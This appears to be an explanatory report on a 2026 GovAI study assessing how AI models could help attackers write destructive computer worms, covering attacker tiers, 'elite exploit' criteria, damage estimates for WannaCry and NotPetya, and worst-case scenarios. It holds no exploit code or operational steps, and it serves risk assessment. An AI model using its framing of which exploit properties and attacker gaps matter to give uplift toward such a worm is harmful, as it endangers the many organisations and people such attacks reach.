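# How AI could lower the barriers to writing destructive computer worms

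## What is a destructive worm, and why might AI make one easier to write?

A computer worm is malware (malicious software) that copies itself from one computer to another without the attacker having to break into each one. Many worms do little harm beyond the copying. A destructive worm also wipes, encrypts or corrupts data on many of the machines it reaches. The two best-known recent examples are WannaCry, which North Korea released in 2017, and NotPetya, which Russia released the same year.

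Building a worm like those took skills that few people have. AI models can now write software and find flaws in it, so they might enable more attackers to build destructive worms, or make the worms more harmful. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) try to quantify part of this risk. Both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research institute. They combine case histories with a simple model of how likely an attack is and what it would cost. They also ran a small survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of high scores in forecasting tournaments.

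Twenty-one people answered the first wave of the survey and 17 answered the second, between July 2025 and January 2026. AI models of that period were good at finding flaws but weak at turning them into working attacks. Halstead and Righetti say that changed dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, so the survey answers reflect older models.

### Worms, viruses and ransomware

Worms and viruses are different kinds of malware, although people often call any malware a virus. NIST, the US government's standards agency, defined a worm in a 2013 guide as a self-contained program that copies itself and usually runs without any help from the user. A virus also copies itself, but only by inserting the copies into other programs or files. It "cannot run by itself", according to NIST's glossary, and does nothing until somebody runs its host program.

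Worms come in two main kinds. Mass-mailing worms travel by email. Many early ones needed the recipient to open an attachment, and then sent themselves to the contacts in that person's address book. Network service worms use a flaw in software that computers use to communicate over a network, and can spread without anyone clicking on anything. Most of the big worms before 2005 travelled by email, whereas WannaCry and NotPetya could spread without any action by their victims.

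Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for unlocking them. Malware counts as ransomware however it reaches the victim. WannaCry was both ransomware and a worm, but criminal gangs more often break into one chosen organisation and encrypt its files. Based on past attacks, Halstead and Righetti think criminals seeking money are unlikely to choose a worm over these targeted attacks.

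Malware can be very destructive without being a worm, as a case from July 2026 shows. SC Media's *Microsoft details GigaWiper destructive backdoor assembled from older tools* (2026) describes a package with three tools for destroying data on a Windows machine, one of which looks like ransomware but encrypts files with a key that nobody can recover. Its operators choose which tool to run, and they install the package only after gaining access by some other route, so each additional organisation means more work for them. A worm's author does most of the work before release, and after that the number of victims no longer depends on how many hours the attacker can put in. This is the main reason worms worry people who think about rare, very large losses.

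### Flaws, exploits and patches

A worm has to get into machines and then do something there. The part that does the intended harm is called the payload. In ransomware, the payload encrypts the files, and in spyware, it captures information and sends it to the attacker.

Getting into a computer usually depends on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is code that takes advantage of one or more vulnerabilities. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability, but only on the computers where it is installed.

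A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about, so no patch exists. Once the vendor learns of the flaw, some time passes before it releases a patch, and more time passes before users install it. Attackers can therefore go on using a flaw long after it has stopped being a secret, as both of the 2017 worms did. (Security researchers call these older flaws "n-days", for the number of days the vendor has known.)

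Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks that require different skills. This matters for judging AI, because a model can be good at finding vulnerabilities and still fail at writing exploits.

Exploits also vary widely in power. Some only give wider permissions to an attacker who already has some access to a machine. Others let the attacker's code escape a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it. Remote code execution exploits are more dangerous because they let the attacker run code on a machine from a distance. Attackers often chain several exploits to get the access they want.

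Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for one that meets four conditions at once:

- It needs no action by the victim, not even a visit to a web page.
- It runs the attacker's code remotely.
- It gives that code high privileges, meaning an administrator's permissions or more.
- It works on more than 10 million systems.

They regard such exploits as the main thing that would-be worm authors lack.

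### Which worms count

Destructive worms are a minority even among famous worms. Halstead and Righetti review 17 major attacks from 1999 to 2017, using the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's dataset, and classify only four as having damaged data: ILOVEYOU, SirCam, WannaCry and NotPetya.

Several of the others caused harm by clogging networks. Melissa, in 1999, spread so fast by email that the traffic brought systems down, but it left the data on infected machines intact. Recovery from a worm like that is likely to be quicker and easier. Other worms, such as Storm Worm in 2007, build botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that an attacker can use to send spam or to flood a website with requests until it stops working. Halstead and Righetti accept that a botnet could cause large losses if it hit the right target, but they think directly damaging a great many victims could do more harm.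 This is a judgement about likely costs, and they do not model the botnet case.

They also exclude spying and physical damage. Flame, malware with worm-like features, collected intelligence in the Middle East. The harm from stolen secrets may be serious, but it is hard to express in dollars. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel launched, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The malware alone cost millions to tens of millions of dollars, and the CIA director at the time estimated that the whole operation, including human agents and tests on mock centrifuges, cost $1 billion to $2 billion. Few attackers could mount such an operation, and better code would supply only part of what they lack.

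The analysis covers only economic losses above $1 billion from worms that damage data. It excludes political consequences, as well as deaths and injuries, such as those caused by disrupted hospitals. It therefore includes NotPetya's cost to firms and consumers, but not its role in Russia's campaign against Ukraine.

Halstead and Righetti also exclude worms that rewrite themselves after release, and cite Conficker, from 2008, as an early example. The exclusion covers any worm that an AI model directs as it spreads, such as the laboratory prototype that Scientific American reported on in June 2026. Their estimates consider AI only as a tool for writing the worm, which is itself ordinary software.

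### Five levels of attacker

How much AI helps depends on the attacker. A tool that greatly expands what a hobbyist can do may add little for a leading intelligence agency. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five levels, TA1 to TA5 (TA stands for "threat actor"), by the most demanding operation each could carry out. The budgets below are for a single operation.

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time for one operation | Maximum budget | Estimated number |
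|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | Hobbyist | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | About 1 million |
| TA2 | Individual professional | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| TA3 | Experienced group, such as a known criminal gang or a well-resourced terrorist organisation | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | 100–1,000 |
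| TA4 | Lesser cyber state, such as North Korea or Iran | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | 10–50 |
| TA5 | Leading cyber state, such as the US, China or Russia | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | About 5 |

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, originally devised the scale to study how AI companies could stop attackers from stealing their models' weights, the learned numbers that encode what a model can do. RAND graded operations, and Halstead and Righetti turned the grades into types of attacker. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, so a strong TA2 attacker and a weak TA3 group may not differ much.

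An attacker's budget rises tenfold from TA1 to TA2 and from TA3 to TA4, but a hundredfold from TA2 to TA3 and from TA4 to TA5. There are fewer attackers at higher levels. If AI gave TA2 individuals an ability that previously took a TA3 group, the number of people who had it would grow by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Only a very small fraction of them would then need to want an attack for one to happen.

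These head counts are less reliable than the table suggests, because they come from the same small survey and the ranges are wide. Halstead and Righetti also count each state as a single attacker, however many separate hacking teams it runs, and assume for simplicity that everyone at a given level is equally capable. That assumption is weakest for TA3. RAND warned that the matching level on its own scale includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, who have little in common beyond a rough level of resources. A ransomware gang with years of practice might be placed at the same level as a terrorist group with money but no hackers.

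### The three-part argument

Halstead and Righetti's case that AI could make destructive worms more dangerous starts from the claim that the 2017 attacks did much less damage than they might have. WannaCry contained what looks like a blunder, which let a researcher halt most of the damage within hours. Russia designed NotPetya to hit Ukraine. And a patch for the flaw that both worms used had been available for one to two months. From this they draw three ways in which AI could raise the danger:

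1. AI could reduce the errors in a worm's code that would otherwise limit its damage.
2. AI could give uplift to attackers who want broad destruction, such as lone individuals at TA1 or TA2 and terrorists at TA3.
3. AI could help attackers find elite exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, for which no patch exists.

Each of these would remove a different limit. Mistakes can hold back any attacker, even a team working for a state, like the one behind WannaCry. An AI model that caught such mistakes would therefore matter even if it never helped amateurs.

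States have the skill to build a destructive worm, but they usually have good reasons not to cause indiscriminate damage around the world, including the risk that the worm hits them or their allies. Some lone individuals and terrorist groups might not be held back by these concerns, but they lack the skill to build one. "Uplift" means what a person can do with AI beyond what they could do with existing tools, so advice they could have found with a search engine does not count.

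Defenders can also limit a worm by installing patches. An organisation that installs every update promptly is protected against a known flaw, but it has no patch for a zero-day until the vendor discovers the flaw and issues a fix. Other defences may still work in the meantime.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If AI makes worm code more reliable but finds no new flaws, patches can still block the worm. If AI finds zero-days but only experts can use them, the number of dangerous attackers barely changes. The claims can also reinforce one another. For example, a TA2 individual who gets a working zero-day exploit from an AI model gains both the skill they lacked and a way around patches.

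Halstead and Righetti try to quantify that combination. They imagine a test result, which they call Elite Exploit Uplift, in which AI enables 25% of TA2 attackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time effort. They then ask about the marginal risk, meaning the expected harm this ability adds beyond what would have happened without it. By default they assume an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot enforce safeguards on its use.

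Halstead and Righetti focused on exploits because this one narrow ability could matter so much for worms. Espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure require a far broader range of skills, and an attacker whose AI model was good at only one of them would still lack the rest. But this focus means that the three claims do not get equal treatment. Their study excludes malware development, as distinct from exploit development, and the imagined test result doesn't cover errors in a worm's code. The claim that AI would prevent such errors may well be right, but it needs evidence from elsewhere.

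## How much damage have worms done, and how much more was possible?

In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread around the world and infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours, until a security researcher triggered a kill switch in its code. The worm encrypted files and demanded a ransom, apparently to raise money for North Korea, but very few victims paid. The best-known victim was England's National Health Service (NHS). Another was the delivery company FedEx (Columbia SIPA, 2022). At Telefónica, a Spanish telecoms company, the worm reached 90% of systems.

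On 27 June 2017 the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, released NotPetya. It entered Ukraine through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most firms there used for their taxes, and spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its creators kept no record of the decryption keys, so paying the ransom could not recover the files. The British and US governments publicly blamed Russia in February 2018.

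A Ukrainian official said that about 10% of the country's computers failed that day and that half of those were beyond repair. The drug company Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, and recovered partly because a power cut in Ghana had already taken one backup server offline. The worm also reached Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft and the bank Sberbank.

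Nobody knows how many machines NotPetya infected. On the first day, Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) reported more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and infections in 64 other countries. Microsoft later counted fewer than 20,000 worldwide, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. Halstead and Righetti estimate about 670,000. They start from one anonymous expert's estimate of 500,000 infections in Ukraine and scale it up because a security company found that Ukraine had 75% of the total.

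Microsoft's count is almost certainly too low. Maersk alone reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, more than twice Microsoft's worldwide figure, though some of those reinstalls may have been precautionary. But the higher figure depends on one person's impression from helping several large organisations recover. This uncertainty affects some of the damage estimates below, which use the number of infections.

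### What NotPetya cost

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks on industrial systems, attributes this estimate to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Halstead and Righetti trace it to Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, and found no published calculation behind it.

A proper estimate of a worm's damage has to include both direct and indirect costs. Direct costs fall on the infected organisations and include lost sales, clean-up and replacement machines. Indirect costs fall on other firms and consumers whose own computers were not infected, for example when a delivery never arrives.

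Halstead and Righetti found only one study that estimates both and explains its method, *Pirates without Borders* by the Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020). The economists searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for firms that NotPetya had hit, and their final list had eight large listed companies. Merck reported losses of $670 million, FedEx $400 million and Maersk $300 million, and the eight together lost $1.8 billion.

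They then identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight companies, and compared them with firms of similar size in the same industry and country that had no link to the eight. The customers' profits fell relative to the comparison group. The suppliers' profits did not fall measurably, and neither did those of the customers' own customers. The drop was concentrated among customers with four or fewer suppliers in the victim's industry, while customers with five or more showed no drop.

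Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' lost profits at $7.3 billion, which they call a conservative estimate. That is four times the direct losses, a ratio that also appears in the journal version (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva 2023). Together, the customers' lost profits and the direct losses come to $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

The $7.3 billion is much less certain than the $1.8 billion. The economists measured a fall in annual operating profit equal to 1.3% of a customer's assets. The standard error was 0.6 percentage points, so from sampling error alone, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 2.5%.

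Converting this into dollars adds another problem. By the study's summary statistics, $7.3 billion is almost exactly 1.3% of the customers' combined *profits*, but the measured fall was 1.3% of their *assets*, which would come to more than $100 billion. That sum isn't credible either, because it assumes that giant companies lost proportionally as much as small ones. The $7.3 billion therefore looks more like a cautious guess than a measurement.

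Halstead and Righetti give other reasons why the total could be too high:

- When an infected firm loses a sale, a rival often gains it, and the economy as a whole loses less than the firm does. If firms in the comparison group picked up that business, the gap between the two groups also overstates the loss.
- Some sales were only late. The German company Beiersdorf moved €35 million of sales from one quarter to the next.

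The estimate could also be too low, because the study leaves out every firm in Ukraine and Russia, as well as government agencies, hospitals and other victims that were not publicly traded companies. Halstead and Righetti adjust for the missing infections in Ukraine and the country's lower incomes, and get about $17 billion.

Halstead and Righetti also estimated NotPetya's worldwide damage from Ukraine's losses. Ukraine's finance minister said that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, or about $560 million, though the head of Ukraine's cyber police, quoted in the same article, called such calculations "rather arbitrary". Spread over 500,000 infections, the loss is around $1,100 each. Scaling this up for richer countries gives a worldwide total of only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti give a range of $3 billion to $10 billion and put more weight on the upper end.

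In a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer could trace $4.9 billion of the $10 billion to particular victims. That sum depends on which figures one accepts. He counts about $1.7 billion for Merck, based on insurance data, while Crosignani and colleagues count $670 million. He also assumes that victims who published no figure lost little. His tally excludes losses to the victims' customers, so the total could still be near $10 billion. The $10 billion estimate is a reasonable order of magnitude, but the true figure could be a third of that or nearly twice as much.

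The loss was about 0.01% of world output, and Johansmeyer argues that the world absorbed it easily. But dollar totals don't show who bore it. Most of the infections were in Ukraine, where incomes were a tenth to a twentieth of those in other affected countries, so each dollar lost there probably did more harm.

### What WannaCry cost

The evidence on WannaCry's losses is weaker. Columbia SIPA puts them at about $4 billion, and other sources give $8 billion. Halstead and Righetti traced both figures to the cyber insurance company Cyence, but could not find the original source or any calculation behind them.

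The paper's own estimate of WannaCry's damage is $1 billion to $4 billion. The top of the range assumes that each of WannaCry's 230,000 infections cost as much as a NotPetya infection, which the paper puts at about $17,000. The paper treats this as an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. But the $17,000 figure is only right if NotPetya infected roughly 670,000 machines. With Microsoft's count of 20,000, each NotPetya infection would have cost $500,000, and the upper bound for WannaCry would exceed $100 billion.

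The bottom of the range is extrapolated from the cost to the NHS. One study put the cost to English hospitals and specialist clinics at about £6 million, and Halstead and Righetti scale this up first to the whole NHS and then to the world. They say they don't have much confidence in the result. Their caution is justified, because the UK health department estimated that the NHS lost £92 million. If the world economy lost the same share of its income as the NHS lost of its budget, the £6 million would imply $4.4 billion worldwide and the £92 million would imply $68 billion.

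### Why the figures for earlier worms are unreliable

WannaCry and NotPetya are far from the most expensive worms by estimated cost. Johansmeyer's dataset lists SoBig (2003) at $65 billion and MyDoom (2004) at $67 billion. It even lists Yaha, a little-known 2002 worm that Indian hackers aimed at Pakistani websites, at about twice the cost of NotPetya.

Johansmeyer warns against relying on these numbers. He explains in The Loop's *Surprising stats* that no central database of such losses existed, so he gathered published estimates for every event above $800 million. Many came from news sites and company blogs, and almost none came with an explanation of how it was calculated. Where sources disagreed, he took the higher figure, because he wanted to show that even the high estimates are lower than many people suppose. That choice can make a big difference, since estimates for SoBig at a single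 congressional hearing in November 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. For Melissa, one source in the dataset gives more than $1 billion, whereas its author's plea agreement gives more than $80 million.

Many of the largest early figures came from one security consultancy, mi2g, which used a secret model and had a commercial interest in publicity. Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004) reviewed such estimates for the US Congress in *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*. Consultancies' estimates of worldwide losses in 2003 ranged from $13 billion for worms and viruses alone to $226 billion for all open attacks. Cashell and colleagues called the underlying method "basically anecdotal". They noted that firms have strong reasons to hide attacks, which made better data hard to get.

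Halstead and Righetti also compared mi2g's figures with an annual survey of US organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI. Between 1999 and 2003, damage from major attacks grew 46-fold according to mi2g, while losses in the survey grew only 1.6-fold. If the dataset's figure for 1999 is right and losses grew at the survey's rate, the total for 2003 would be $4 billion rather than $120 billion. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high. If so, NotPetya may well be the most expensive cyberattack ever.

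### How bad could 2017 have been?

The largest loss so far doesn't show how large a loss can get, although *Cyber security of OT networks* treats NotPetya's $10 billion as the most damage one attack of this kind can do. In 2000, ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million machines within ten days, many times more than either of the 2017 worms.

Halstead and Righetti make three rough estimates of what a worst-case version of the 2017 attacks would have cost at the time. One extrapolates from WannaCry's infections, which doubled about every 1.2 hours before the kill switch. They assume that the doubling would have continued, that nobody would have installed the patch, and that each infection would have cost the same as the real ones, which is about $8,700 per machine if the actual damage was $2 billion.

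In eight more hours, infections would then have doubled 6.7 times, growing about 100-fold to 24 million machines and causing $210 billion in damage. Thirteen more hours instead of eight would have brought the totals to 444 million machines and $3.9 trillion, nearly 5% of a year's world output.

These numbers are too high, for several reasons:

- **Growth slows.** A worm runs out of new machines to infect. Only about 400 million computers ran a version of Windows that WannaCry could attack, so the 13-hour figure is impossible. In the standard model of an epidemic with a limited population, infections after 13 hours would be about 200 million, less than half as many. After eight hours, however, the same model gives 22 million, hardly fewer than before. Slower growth therefore cuts the $3.9 trillion to somewhat under $2 trillion, but barely changes the $210 billion.
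- **Defenders react.** The longer an attack lasts, the more organisations disconnect their machines or install the patch. Halstead and Righetti think this makes damage above $200 billion less plausible.
- **Damage does not rise in step with infections.** A company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have had to stop work, so losing the other 90% adds less. Cleaning 100 million machines also costs less than 100 times as much as cleaning one million, because the same methods work on all of them. Halstead and Righetti's guess is that this makes damage above $100 billion less plausible.

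Another of their estimates scales up Ukraine's loss to the whole world. The finance minister said NotPetya cost Ukraine 0.5% of its GDP, and the same share of world GDP would have been $408 billion. All the doubts about the minister's figure apply to this estimate too.

Their remaining estimate is based on the cost of replacing destroyed computers. If the worm had ruined 5% of the world's two billion computers, the same share it reportedly ruined in Ukraine, that would be 100 million machines. At $500 each, replacing them would cost $50 billion. (Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) This leaves out lost business, so the true cost would be higher.

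In 2019, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a more detailed exercise in which a criminal gang releases a ransomware worm called Bashe. The worm enters companies through deceptive emails and then spreads inside them. Lloyd's described its three scenarios as unlikely but plausible. Halstead and Righetti inferred the numbers of computers in the two larger scenarios from the smallest one.

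| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices running a targeted system | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Computers encrypted | 30 million | 60 million | 73 million |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect loss | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total loss | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

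The X1 scenario adds the deletion of backups. About 85% of the direct loss in each scenario comes from interrupted business, and most of the rest comes from cleanup. Ransom payments account for only $1 billion to $2 billion. This is consistent with real attacks, where *Cyber security of OT networks* found that ransoms were typically less than 5% of the total cost.

Lloyd's estimated how many companies in each sector would fall victim, instead of assuming that infections would double until no targets were left. But Halstead and Righetti could not tell what its estimates of lost revenue were based on, or exactly how it calculated the indirect losses. Lloyd's also assumed that the worm would reach only about 15% of the machines in a typical infected company. In 2017 the share was sometimes far higher, including 90% at one Ukrainian bank.

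The cost per machine in these scenarios is about $2,600 to $2,800, less than a third of the $8,700 in the WannaCry extrapolation. At the Lloyd's cost per machine, the 24 million infections after eight more hours would have cost about $65 billion instead of $210 billion. Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case worm in 2017 could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion, ten times the usual figure for NotPetya. That seems a fair summary of the estimates, but they share many of the same weak inputs, so their rough agreement supports the conclusion less than it appears to.

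The figure is also close to a much older estimate. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, reported on a paper by Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. They imagined a hostile state with months to prepare a Windows worm that would do as much economic damage as possible to the United States. They estimated $50 billion or more in direct damage, and over $100 billion with slightly higher inputs.

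Weaver and Paxson assumed that a worm would infect 50 million computers. To support that figure, they pointed out that eight million infected machines had contacted Microsoft for a tool to remove Blaster, a 2003 worm released almost a month after the patch for the flaw it used. Their estimate covered only the United States and left out knock-on losses and damage to critical infrastructure. A third researcher, Stuart Staniford, took his name off the paper because he thought the estimate was too low. More than twenty years later, no worm is known to have done damage on the scale they estimated.

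### Does the 2017 figure hold today?

Computers are harder to infect than they used to be. Most of WannaCry's victims ran Windows 7, and Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by the worm. Older security software mostly looked for known malicious code, whereas newer products look for unusual behaviour, such as one machine suddenly trying to contact many others. They may therefore catch even a worm that uses a zero-day. To get past them, a worm would need to be more complex than WannaCry or NotPetya, and so harder to write.

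For these reasons, Halstead and Righetti think the worst-case damage for 2017 is at the higher end of what is feasible now. They take about $150 billion, roughly the middle Lloyd's scenario, as an upper bound for a worm today and $10 billion as a lower bound, though they start the range at $1 billion when they calculate the overall risk. They admit it is hard to know how well current defences would work against a worm that nobody has seen.

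A 2025 survey of 93 cybersecurity experts suggests that a worm could still spread very widely. *Key insights into systemic cyber risk*, by the cyber risk modelling company CyberCube and the reinsurer Munich Re, reports the results. Most of the experts thought that a severe malware event could infect a quarter of the world's systems, with 15% fully compromised. None foresaw an event that fully compromised more than half. Another attack on the scale of WannaCry or NotPetya would not surprise them.

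ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* reports that the experts would find it surprising if malware infected 10% of systems, and shocking but possible if it infected a quarter. They would expect an outbreak of that size to take about a week to reach its first 5%, but did not rule out 12 hours. They also thought that good patching, backups and divisions within a network could cut an organisation's chance of being affected by 50% to 80%.

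A quarter of two billion computers is 500 million, about seven times as many as in the most severe Lloyd's scenario. The survey asked for extreme outcomes as well as average ones, and no real attack has been nearly large enough to test the answers. Multiplying 500 million by a cost per machine would overstate the damage, for the same reasons that the WannaCry extrapolation does. Still, the answers give some reason to doubt the Lloyd's assumption that a worst case would stop at tens of millions of machines.

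Dependence on software increases the potential damage, and Halstead and Righetti do not adjust for it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed many Windows machines at once, grounding flights and cutting some hospitals off from patient records. It was an accident, and most systems were running again quickly, but Delta Air Lines claims in a lawsuit that it lost more than $500 million. Of the eight companies in Crosignani and colleagues' study of NotPetya, only Merck lost that much.

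A destructive worm would take longer to recover from, and the cost of an outage seems to grow faster than its length. The experts in the 2025 survey estimated that a company would lose about 1% of its annual revenue if it lost its main cloud provider for one day. Half of them said that a five-day outage would cost at least seven times as much. Better security probably makes a $100 billion worm less likely than it was in 2017, but a worm that got through could cost each victim more, so the total damage could exceed $150 billion.

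## Have coding mistakes limited worms, and could AI remove them?

The claim that AI could make worms more dangerous by preventing errors relies heavily on one case, WannaCry. Analysts found several serious mistakes in it, even though a state had built it. But only one of those mistakes clearly reduced the damage, and some other worms did more harm because their authors made mistakes.

### What went wrong with WannaCry

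When WannaCry broke out on 12 May 2017, Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who blogged as MalwareTech, noticed that the worm's code contained an unregistered web address. He registered it for $10.69 because researchers often use such addresses to monitor malware, and learned only later that WannaCry stopped if it could reach that address. He describes this in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017).

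The worm had been spreading for about seven hours. After that, according to Halstead and Righetti, it encrypted no new machines and spread much more slowly. A few more hours could have made the damage many times greater.

Hutchins was lucky, but somebody else would probably have registered the address before long. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that registering addresses found in malware is so common that someone was bound to try this one. Luck determined how many hours passed before someone did.

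It is unclear whether WannaCry's kill switch was a coding error, because nobody outside the team that wrote the worm knows why it had one. The team may have wanted a way to turn the worm off. Hutchins first guessed that the kill switch was a clumsy attempt to detect whether a researcher was studying the code. Virus Bulletin found none of the theories satisfactory, and years later SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations* still described the reason as a mystery.

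The other well-known mistakes concerned the ransom. TIME's list of the operators' "self-defeating mistakes" included being unable to tell which victims had paid. An early count in SecurityWeek found just over 260 payments, worth about $78,000, and the total eventually reached about $250,000. If the worm did at least $1 billion in damage, its victims lost at least $4,000 for every dollar the attackers received.

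These mistakes hurt the attackers without protecting anybody else. SecurityWeek's interview with Hutchins also says that the decryption did not work, so victims could not recover their files and WannaCry was in effect a wiper. Better code would have made the attack more profitable, but victims who paid might have lost less. (A profitable worm might also have encouraged its makers to release another, so the payment errors could have limited later harm.)

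### Did WannaCry escape before it was finished?

Hutchins told the podcast Darknet Diaries in 2025 that WannaCry looked like a work in progress that had leaked early. The malware analyst Jake Williams had already come to the same view in 2017. In Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry*, he called it "version 0.0" and said he was certain its makers had never meant to release it in that state. He thought it had probably escaped from a test machine.

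The timing is consistent with this, since three months before the attack researchers found an early version of WannaCry that could not yet spread by itself. But Hutchins and Williams mainly infer an accident from the poor quality of the code, and a rushed team could have written the same code and released it on purpose. Soon after the first version, the attackers also released one that fixed the payment problem, according to the security company Symantec. So they tried to profit from the outbreak, whether or not they had meant to start it.

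Whether WannaCry leaked before it was finished affects how much we can learn from it about AI. Halstead and Righetti take its errors as a sign that even a state team can find it hard to write a worm, though they mention the leak theory too. If that theory is right, the errors are weak evidence that worms are hard to write, because any unfinished program has mistakes. The team's big mistake would then have been failing to contain the worm. An AI model that wrote better code might have helped them finish sooner, but it would not have stopped the leak.

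### Mistakes that made worms worse

The first worm to cause widespread disruption on the internet did so because its author misjudged how fast it would reinfect machines. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that he meant to spread quietly. It infected the same machines repeatedly, and the copies used so much computing power that many machines became unusable. A common but very rough estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm destroyed no files, and if it had worked as Morris intended, many of its victims might not have noticed it for some time.

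NotPetya is a more important example because its code was good. Nicholas Weaver, who had co-written the 2004 estimate of worst-case worm damage, analysed it the day after its release. In *Thoughts on the NotPetya Ransomware Attack* (2017), he found that it spread reliably and apparently had no major bugs, which he took as a sign of good development and testing.

The ransom part, which raised only about $10,000, was an exception. Weaver thought that either criminals had written an excellent worm and then botched the one part that would pay them, or somebody had disguised sabotage as a crime. The second explanation turned out to be right. The apparent incompetence was probably deliberate, which is a reason to be cautious about outsiders' lists of a worm's "errors".

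Russia does not seem to have intended the damage NotPetya did outside Ukraine, some of it to Russian companies. Halstead and Righetti think a substantial share of the economic damage may have been accidental. The code worked, but the attackers either misjudged how connected Ukrainian networks were to the rest of the world or did not care enough to find out.

The table sorts the reported mistakes into ordinary bugs and errors of judgement. A bug makes a program do something its author did not intend, while in an error of judgement the program works as intended but the author is wrong about the consequences.

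| Worm | What went wrong | Kind of mistake | Effect on the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | It overloaded the machines it infected | Judgement | Increased it |
| WannaCry, 2017 | A researcher could trigger a kill switch | Unknown; perhaps a design choice | Greatly reduced it |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Payments and decryption failed | Bugs or unfinished work | Probably increased it for victims who paid |
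| WannaCry, 2017 | It may have escaped early | Containment | Unclear; the outbreak came sooner, but with a flawed worm |
| NotPetya, 2017 | It spread far beyond Ukraine | Judgement | Increased it |

Five cases from three worms are too few for a general rule, and they leave out worms that failed so badly that nobody heard of them. Bugs may have stopped many of those. But the cases show that fewer mistakes would not always mean more damage, since a version of NotPetya that did exactly what Russia wanted would probably have done much less.

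### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, seeks to explain in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) why cyberattacks so often disappoint the states that launch them. He argues that attackers want speed, intensity (the strength of the effects) and control, but that a gain in one tends to bring losses in the other two. He bases the argument on a case study of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine.

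The trade-offs arise because attackers have to work secretly inside other people's systems. As Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare, they need time to learn how those systems work and where they are weak, so an attacker who hurries understands the target less well and has less control over what happens. A victim who discovers the attackers can usually shut them out with simple measures such as installing patches or removing the malware. Attackers who want bigger effects usually have to disturb more systems, which makes discovery and unexpected results more likely.

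NotPetya fits this pattern. The attackers spent about six months on it and achieved very strong effects, but could not confine them to Ukraine.

Some writers dispute how much the trade-offs matter. Healey (2022) objected that the theory leaves out several key factors in concluding that cyber operations have limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation that relies on secret exploitation is subject to the trilemma, and that such operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. A War on the Rocks article about US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, suggests that at least some of the slowness is avoidable. It attributes delays of weeks or months to how the force is organised, not to the technology.

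AI could most easily loosen the limit on speed. Much of the delay comes from reading unfamiliar code, looking for weaknesses and writing software, and AI models can do all three faster than people. An attacker could use the time saved to act sooner, or to study the target more carefully and gain some control.

Control is harder to improve, because it depends on facts about the victims' networks that the attacker and the model may not have. Nobody could have learned from NotPetya's code alone which foreign companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to their head offices. A model that knew how companies usually arrange their networks might have warned that the worm would spread beyond Ukraine, but the attackers would still have had to ask and then act on the answer.

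Better control would also reduce the harm each attack does to bystanders, but states might launch more attacks, so total damage could rise or fall. Russia has not released another worm since NotPetya, and Halstead and Righetti suggest that fear of a backlash from collateral damage may be one reason. If AI halved the average damage from a state's worm but tripled the number of attacks, total damage would rise by 50%, though nobody has good estimates of either number.

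The trilemma offers much less protection against an attacker who wants damage everywhere, because that attacker loses nothing by giving up control. The theory is about how useful an attack is to the attacker, which can differ greatly from how much harm it does, as NotPetya showed.

### How reliable is code written by AI?

Halstead and Righetti expect an AI model that is good at writing powerful exploits to be good at writing the other parts of a worm, because both depend on general coding ability. This is plausible, but it is an inference from how models are built, and it is about a model's best work. A worm author who wanted to avoid WannaCry's fate would also care how often the model gets things right.

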